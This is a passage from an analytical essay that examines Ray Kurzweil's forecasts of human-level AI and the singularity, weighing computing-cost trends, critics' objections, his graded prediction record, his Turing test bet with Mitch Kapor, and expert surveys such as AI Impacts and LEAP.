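Kurzweil reports in the 2024 book that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, so anyone who predicted in 2005 that the trend was about to end was wrong. But the formula he fitted in 2001 implied a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the gain he found. He had expected the doubling time to keep shrinking from about one year. By his own figures, it has averaged 16 months since 2005, so computing per dollar has grown exponentially, but its growth rate has not kept rising as he expected.

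The economist William Nordhaus compiled a separate record of computing costs. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, he found that performance per dollar had improved by an average of 55% a year since 1940, doubling every 19 months, which is very close to Kurzweil's average. But the pace was uneven, at less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Kurzweil's newer chart starts in 1939, close to that break, so it mostly shows the fast era. Kurzweil says that approximate figures for earlier machines extend the trend back to the 1880s, but a break is hard to reconcile with a single law that has operated since before the electronic computer.

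Studies of comparable chips find slower growth. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI looked at 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, and about every two years for the processors popular in AI research. Kurzweil picks the best machine he can find for each date, so his chart also includes gains from the move from general-purpose processors to specialized ones. AI chips have also gained a lot by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. This helps in training neural networks, but a calculation with a four-bit number isn't equivalent to one from 1939, and numbers already reduced to four bits can't be shortened much further.

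Falling computing prices explain only a modest part of recent AI progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or about 2.2 doublings a year. Ho and colleagues estimated in the same year that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, equivalent to another 1.5 doublings a year. Together, these make about 3.7 doublings a year. Cheaper computing contributed about half a doubling by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's figures, or three-quarters by Kurzweil's. The rest came from better algorithms and from companies spending more and training their models for longer.

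In the 2025 talk Kurzweil said that the overall gain is hardware multiplied by software, and his 2001 model includes rising expenditure. But his calculation of the dates has no term for algorithms, and it uses total worldwide spending, when the amount one company would put into one model mattered more. If AI does reach human level by 2029, this will partly be because better algorithms and higher spending made up for slower growth in computing per dollar than he expected. Algorithms and spending may behave differently from chip prices. A company that has gone from spending $1 million on a model to spending $1 billion can't repeat that increase many times, because the economy isn't large enough.

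### Logistic curves and the chart of paradigm shifts

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of a logistic curve for an exponential. He argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that a logistic process that has reached its apparent "knee" will grow only about a hundredfold more. Kurzweil placed the knee at about 2005, and by his count computing per dollar has since risen 11,200-fold. So either the knee was not in about 2005 or the hundredfold limit does not apply to computing. Modis could still be right that there is a ceiling, but he did not know how high it was.

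Kurzweil used the physicist Seth Lloyd's theoretical maximum of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer, and thought that about 10⁴² could be reached without producing much heat. Both figures are far above what the 2045 forecast needs. But chipmakers are likely to reach limits of cost, energy and heat long before they reach Lloyd's maximum.

Modis's other objection concerns great innovations, which Kurzweil calls paradigm shifts. In 2021 Modis wrote that if the acceleration were real, the preceding twenty years should have produced about five milestones comparable to the transistor, nuclear energy, DNA or the internet, and that he could find none. This is one of the few direct tests of the broader law, but the result depends on who chooses the milestones. A biologist might nominate gene editing. Deep learning had already been a practical success for nine years, and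 its importance looks much greater now than it did in 2021. People recognize milestones late, so the most recent years on any list will seem to have fewer of them.

The opposite bias may have produced Kurzweil's most famous chart, which plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that evolution and technology have accelerated together for billions of years.

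The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Splitting the appearance of the first cells, animals and mammals into stages would shorten the gaps between events. Kurzweil answered with a version that used 15 lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points again fell close to a line. This is a good reply to the charge that he chose the events to suit his theory, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the lists share. Anyone who writes a history of the universe will probably give the last thousand years more entries than a random thousand years of the Jurassic. The sources also overlap, since two of the lists came from Modis, who drew on several of the others.

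The chart's axes also contribute to the appearance of acceleration. The gap between an event and the next one can never be longer than the time from that event to the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Only old events can be followed by long gaps, which pulls the points toward a downward path even if nothing has accelerated. Kelly's remark that Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 follows from this, because the line always heads toward the date when the chart is drawn.

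A straight line on this chart indicates hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. If each gap is half of the time remaining, for example, the events come 8 billion years ago, then 4, 2 and 1, and infinitely many fit in before the present, when their rate becomes infinite. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. If that had held for the previous 300 years, a shift that took five years in 2001 would have taken about five billion years in 1701. He avoids this absurd result by adding that the acceleration has itself accelerated, but then the chart can't be used to predict the next doubling time.

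Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century will see 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate is based on the same doubling. He counted each decade at the rate reached in its last year, while smooth growth would give about 15,000 years. Either number would be hard to confirm, because he gives no unit of progress. The chart is his reason for treating the century-long trend in computer prices as part of a much older one, and therefore as likely to outlast any particular kind of chip. He did not use it to calculate 2029 or 2045.

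### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software step in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument that human-level software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains without understanding them, or something equivalent that engineers build from scratch. Allen expected none of these by 2045. He doubted the first mainly because of what he called the complexity brake, meaning that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. Brain science could therefore slow down while computers continued to improve.

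Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who thinks a singularity is possible, wrote in *The Singularity Is Far*, his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, that researchers learn to avoid estimating how long a distant goal will take. Mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the best of their predecessors could say very little about how far away the proofs were. If he is right, nobody in 2005 had grounds for predicting that the software would take one decade rather than three, or for ruling out one decade.

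In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. One of these arguments limits how complex the brain's design can be. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, most of them repetitive, and compresses to between 30 and 100 million. The brain's initial plan must fit into that, which makes it smaller than Microsoft Word. Much of the brain also repeats a few patterns. The genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain copies it billions of times. Kurzweil added that engineers don't have to imitate every detail, and pointed to artificial pancreases, which regulate insulin without simulating each cell of the organ.

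The genome limits the length of the plan for the brain, but a short plan can be very hard to work out. Biologists have had the sequence of the human genome for more than twenty years and still can't work out the design of a brain from it. Kurzweil also acknowledges that the brain's complexity grows about a billionfold as a person interacts with the world, so most of what an adult brain contains is not in the plan. His argument better supports the claim that a fairly simple learning system can acquire very complicated abilities if it gets enough experience.

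This is close to what AI companies did. They built large neural networks from fairly short programs, only loosely inspired by the brain, and trained them on vast amounts of text. Allen's complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it did not stop them, because they built AI from scratch instead of reverse engineering the brain. Kurzweil had called reverse engineering the "most compelling scenario", but it contributed much less than he expected. He did better with an idea he mentioned almost in passing in 2001, that by the 2010s computers would learn to read and could then work through all the world's literature. His 2029 forecast may come true even though AI did not develop in the way he used to justify it.

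Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was one of Kurzweil's harshest critics. In a 2007 interview he compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, because a reader could not separate the sound ideas from the crazy ones. At the time he thought machines with human-level minds were very far off. In a 2023 interview he said that recent AI systems had overturned some of his deepest beliefs, and that he feared machines would soon leave humanity far behind.

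Hofstadter changed his mind because of what the systems could do, and he did not adopt the law of accelerating returns. His reversal is evidence that a well-informed sceptic had badly underestimated how soon capable AI would arrive, which supports the forecast for 2029 but adds little support for the one for 2045. Hofstadter now fears that machines will eclipse people, while Kurzweil expects people to merge with them.

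## The record of earlier dated predictions

Kurzweil is one of many people who have predicted when machine intelligence would arrive, and most of the predicted dates that have passed were wrong. How much this counts against forecasts for the next few years depends on why the earlier predictions failed.

### Good, Moravec and Vinge

Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He did not calculate this date, but listed it among his paper's conclusions, which he described as mainly his own opinions. The century ended without anything close to the machine he had defined. AI now outperforms people at some intellectual activities, but no system far surpasses everyone at all of them. Good also expected such a machine to use a very large artificial neural network, and this guess has held up much better, since today's leading AI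 systems are neural networks.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were bolder. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, lists both predictions as falsified.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human retina with robot vision programs, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ calculations a second. From the trend in computer prices, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed and humanlike ability by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed in 2003 for about $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card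 was as fast. Moravec's extrapolation of computing prices was, if anything, too cautious, but his date for humanlike machines was too early because he assumed that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

In the 1980s Kurzweil forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. The hardware trend gave a good date because programmers by then knew how to turn faster hardware into better chess, though nobody yet knew how to turn it into general intelligence.

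In *Robot* (1999), Moravec delayed his forecast for human-level machines by thirty years, to about 2040. He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but this explains only about five of those years if computing per dollar doubles every 18 months. Most of the delay came from his new expectation that robots would develop in four generations, a decade apart, with minds roughly on the level of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. It is too early to judge the 2040 date, but the predicted sequence already looks wrong, because AI systems were writing essays and computer programs before anyone had built a robot as agile as a mouse.

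Vinge also relied largely on the hardware trend, citing Moravec. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, 2005 to 2030. He also wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work. Computing per dollar kept improving, so this sign against his forecast did not appear. The forecast period has four years left, so nobody can call the forecast right or wrong yet. The period also spans 25 years, which makes the forecast much more likely to come true than one for a single year.

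In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made a similar case from estimates of the brain's processing power. He expected superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made far more dated predictions than any of these people. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 of them entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within the next year or two. These two groups make up 86% of the total. He graded 17 partly correct and only 3 wrong.

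For a more independent check, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people made 531 assessments in total, each working through the statements in a different random order. One graded all 172 and another only ten. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, they found 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly, but its members chose which statements to grade, so its result is less reliable.

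Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers, who made more than 3,000 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
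| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The rest were partly correct, in Kurzweil's review, or impossible to decide.

Predictions that came true late do not explain the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42%. In the instructions he published in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Armstrong gave every prediction for 2009 until 2011 to come true. He also told the volunteers not to mark a prediction down for being trivial. But they could not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt, and had to judge it by what a reader in 1999 would have expected from it. Kurzweil usually judged such statements more generously.

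He had predicted, for example, that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings and earrings. He graded this correct, partly because people carried phones and iPods in their pockets, citing a line of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. But a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the jacket, and very few people in 2009 wore a ring with a computer in it. His other examples, such as the processors in hearing aids, fit the prediction better.

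Kurzweil also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. This was false of laptops, but true if cameras and MP3 players count as portable computers, as he says they do. He cites the original passage in support, but it describes devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, and most cameras and MP3 players of 2009 did none of these. Touchscreen phones have since made the prediction true on almost any reading.

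The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil half marks for a passage whose only bold claim failed. Dividing the text can also lower his score, because one mistaken idea may produce several false statements. All the graders agreed that five of the statements for 2019 were false, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike images of people who are somewhere else.

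Even numerical predictions can be disputed. Kurzweil expected the best supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. He later said he was off by a few years, since IBM was building such a machine for 2012, while a critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". In late 2010 the fastest supercomputer ran at only about an eighth of the predicted speed. Supercomputer speeds were growing so fast that an eightfold shortfall was equivalent to a delay of about three years, and each side described the error in the way that supported its view.

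The programmer Dan Luu gives the lowest grade. In *Futurist predictions*, he checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% figure, and found 7% of them accurate. Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of assuming exponential growth almost everywhere and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual rise in the United States was about 0.2 years. Kurzweil has since moved the date to 2029, and now puts the gain at about four months a year, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* (2026). By his own figures, the gain has shrunk since 2001, although the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing.

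It is hard to say whether 42% is a good score, because nobody asked other forecasters in 1999 to predict the same things. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, thought the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's assessment of them very inaccurate. Many of the statements were specific enough that a random guess would rarely have been right. The score Kurzweil gave himself is not usable as evidence for his 2029 or 2045 forecasts. The drop from 42% to 24% suggests his predictions are less accurate over twenty years than over ten.

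The kinds of mistakes Kurzweil made probably matter more for his forecast of human-level AI than his average accuracy. One commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better with software. Carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon chips by 2019, but speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for everyday use. He also forecast wide use of both neural networks and genetic algorithms, and was right about neural networks. This pattern makes his date for AI more credible than his dates for medicine or brain implants. However, people noticed it only after the results were in, so it is weaker evidence than a pattern predicted beforehand.

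### The bet on a Turing test by 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go, with interest, to a charity the winner chooses. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions, and that a skilled judge could expose a machine that had only read about them.

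Alan Turing did not specify how long the conversation in his test should last or how skilled the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives rules that fill these gaps. Each of three judges chats by text for two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The judge then labels each candidate human or machine and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people. A session includes at least three such trials, though the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. A committee made up of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member they choose together selects the judges and the human candidates.

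In 1950, Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction, not the standard for passing. Machines did not reach that level by 2000, but they have since. In an online game described in the same paper, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, and they recognized the models only 60% of the time.

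*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a stricter version of the test. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which one was human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Judges who could not tell the two apart would have picked it about 50% of the time, so these judges did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

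Without the instruction to play a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* quotes Bergen's explanation that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This limitation would not matter for the bet, because the rules don't prohibit the programmers from preparing a character in advance. The score of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, matters more. Judges took it for the human in 23% of its games, which suggests they were not very demanding.

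Later tests have had closer results. The journal version, published in May 2026, included a replication with 15-minute conversations, in which judges picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59.3% of the time, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT‑4.5 can be mistaken for a human*. The longer conversations or the change of model may explain the lower score, but the two figures alone aren't enough to separate these causes. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges reached the right verdict in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, with three undecided, although the researchers, based in Finland, had expected their language and culture to make imitation harder. This is very close to guessing, but 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the judges.

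None of these results settles the bet, because none of the tests followed its rules. The judges were students and other volunteers, whereas Kapor will have a say in choosing the judges for the bet. The bet also calls for two-hour interviews, while the longest conversations with GPT-5 lasted 15 minutes. The extra time would let a judge check earlier answers for contradictions or try tricks known to confuse language models. Jones and Bergen discuss longer tests and expert judges, and cite the rules of the bet as an example. Still, the results count against Kapor's reasoning, because systems without a body, trained mostly on text, now pass for people in ordinary conversation. He would need the longer interview to reveal what they lack.

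Kurzweil himself has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected the claim, published a transcript of his own conversation with the program, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success. In September 2025 the 524 participants in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass under the rules of the bet in time.

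In his 2010 review, Kurzweil wrote that in his forthcoming film an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He said that Kapor would then win their bet, but that his own vision of the future would be "essentially correct". This is fair as a comment on their disagreement, since Kapor seemed to doubt that machines would pass for centuries, if ever. But Kurzweil used the same reasoning to raise his count of correct predictions from 115 to 127. An error of four years is small in a forecast made 27 years ahead, but it would have been large in his forecasts for 2009.

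### Ninety-five predictions and the Maes–Garreau claim

Famous forecasts may be unrepresentative. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) therefore used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of the 95 forecasters put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of their forecast. One explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a forecaster's work seem important now, without risking embarrassment until late in their career.

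The paper also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, and both authors agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, and not whether the predictor was an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

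Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% gave dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. Half of that last group put human-level AI more than 75 years ahead. Predictions of "about twenty years" were therefore common but far from universal. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, which could explain why the AGI researchers were so optimistic.

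Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012, and most of them had placed AI about as many years ahead as the other forecasts did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a warning that newer forecasts might suffer from the same biases. But nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed was bound to have failed, whether AI was going to arrive in 2030 or never. These failures show that confident experts can be wrong by decades, which justifies wide margins of error, but they do not show that later forecasts are wrong.

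Since 1999, Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, while the time left has shrunk from thirty years to three. Keeping the date fixed makes the prediction testable, though not necessarily correct, whereas a forecaster who always says "twenty years" is never tested. Kurzweil has, however, postponed his date for rapidly rising life expectancy.

In 2007, Kevin Kelly proposed that people tend to predict that a technology that could save them from death will arrive just before they would otherwise die. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they had collected. Only 12 of these (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the data did not support the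 law.

Their test does not rule out a weaker claim, that people prefer dates they can hope to live to see. But most people of working age can expect to live another twenty years, so twenty-year forecasts would fit this pattern even if nobody thought about death. Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he has written about wanting to live long enough to benefit. That is a good reason to check his assumptions about medicine with particular care, but his hopes do not determine whether his calculations about computing are right.

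## What surveys of experts and forecasters say

A single forecaster's date may reflect that person's hopes or one bad assumption. Surveys reduce this risk by collecting answers from hundreds or thousands of people. Few of the questions concern the singularity itself. Most participants give a date for human-level AI, and some also say what they expect afterwards. The dates given have become much earlier since 2022 but still differ by decades depending on who answers and on the exact question.

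### From individual answers to one date

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues ask each participant for three estimates of when a milestone will be reached, using one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, participants name the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it will be reached by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away.

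*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) then fits a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every year. It averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% in the end, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a real chance that the milestone will never come. It also has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually misses at least one of the three points.

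Averaging can make the final date very sensitive to a few participants' answers. Suppose half the participants are certain that AI will reach a milestone within ten years, and the other half are certain that it will take a hundred. The average probability then stays at 50% for ninety years, so if a few people change sides, the reported date jumps by most of a century. Real answers are less extreme, but they vary widely.

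### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues answered a survey about the future of AI. Some forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. Other participants forecast the "full automation of labor", meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116.

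AI Impacts published a fourth wave in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
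| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecasts put full automation after HLMI, but it should come no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one question or the other, so the two groups should have held similar views. For both questions, the researchers also told participants to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

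Most of the gap therefore looks like a framing effect, a difference caused by how a question is asked. Before participants estimated when full automation would arrive, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. This probably made them think of the hardest cases, while "every task" in the HLMI question is easy to read abstractly. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

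The forecasts also depend on whether participants are given fixed years or fixed probabilities. In 2023, participants given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, or by about 2040. Those given fixed years put a 50% chance on it within 34 years, or by about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. In a third approach, the researchers asked participants how much of the way to human level their own area of AI had come during their career, then extended that pace. The median result was 19 years. So one group of participants, surveyed in a single month, gave dates from about 2040 to 2116 for nearly the same achievement.

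Changes between waves are more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 was far too large to be due to chance, and researchers from the four newly added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Tasks expected within a few years have less room to move, which explains part of the difference. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, and it may have changed participants' general impression of AI more than their view of any particular task.

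### Answers about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asked about a version of Good's argument, in which feedback from AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29% of participants thought it likely or quite likely that this argument was broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was "even chance" (41–60%).

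This is weaker support than it may appear, because the argument contains the word "could", and a person can accept it without expecting the explosion to happen. Two other questions asked for probabilities directly. The median participant gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance after thirty years. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. The typical AI researcher in 2023 therefore saw an intelligence explosion as a real possibility but did not expect one. If the thirty years start in 2047, superintelligence does not become more likely than not until the 2070s, decades after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

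### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a newer survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members answer new questions every month, so the institute can follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, covers the answers of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public.

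In Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists gave dates for the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

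The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is

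0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%, which lies midway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. The date with even odds is therefore in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians of several answers as one person's opinion, so it is only approximate.)

In December 2024, AI Impacts participants gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. That is about fifteen years earlier than the date by which LEAP's experts gave AGI the same chance, even though LEAP's test is easier because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person. The gap is about as large as the whole shift in HLMI dates since 2022. The two surveys asked different people, and LEAP's panelists may have thought of more ways to fall short because they read a longer definition.

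Panelists also placed AI on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% for agriculture and 11% for the rise of humans, the highest level. Superforecasters gave 8.5% for the highest level. Vinge and Kurzweil had in mind a change about as large as the rise of humans, so the experts' 11% is perhaps the nearest thing to an expert probability for the singularity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on Wave 10 in June and July 2026, also suggests that experts consider change on that scale unlikely, since the median expert expected even rapid AI progress to raise growth in advanced economies to only 5% a year in 2050.

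Participants on Metaculus expect general AI much sooner. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and had fallen to 2031 by 2025. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043 in 2023. Metaculus and Samotsvety each used their own definition of general AI, which may again explain some of the difference from LEAP.

### The dispute over predicting other panelists

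In LEAP's first wave, panelists read three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute reported that the average expert gave the scenario a 23% chance, although the panelists had not given a probability for any scenario.

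Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the difference matters. Take a panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. This person expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it does not. The average expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

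The panelist's belief is 23%, but the best answer is 36% because the institute scores answers by their squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster said he had answered the simpler question by mistake. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

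The institute asked experts to predict the panel's votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the votes and score the predictions. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the question separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what the expert thinks peers will say, and that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. The institute nevertheless corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal, who accepted that this was one question out of 18, proposed asking experts for both a probability, to learn what they believe, and a prediction of the votes, to score them.

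Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher, and that panelists could not choose anything slower. Setting the lowest option too high can bias answers toward faster progress. By late 2026 this objection seemed stronger for robots than for research. In the slow scenario, humans still make almost all scientific breakthroughs, and AI had already gone beyond that in mathematics.

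The AGI dates from Wave 8 have a milder version of the same problem. Panelists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2045. This is another reason 2050 may be somewhat later than when the experts expect a system to pass the tests.

### How the forecasts have scored

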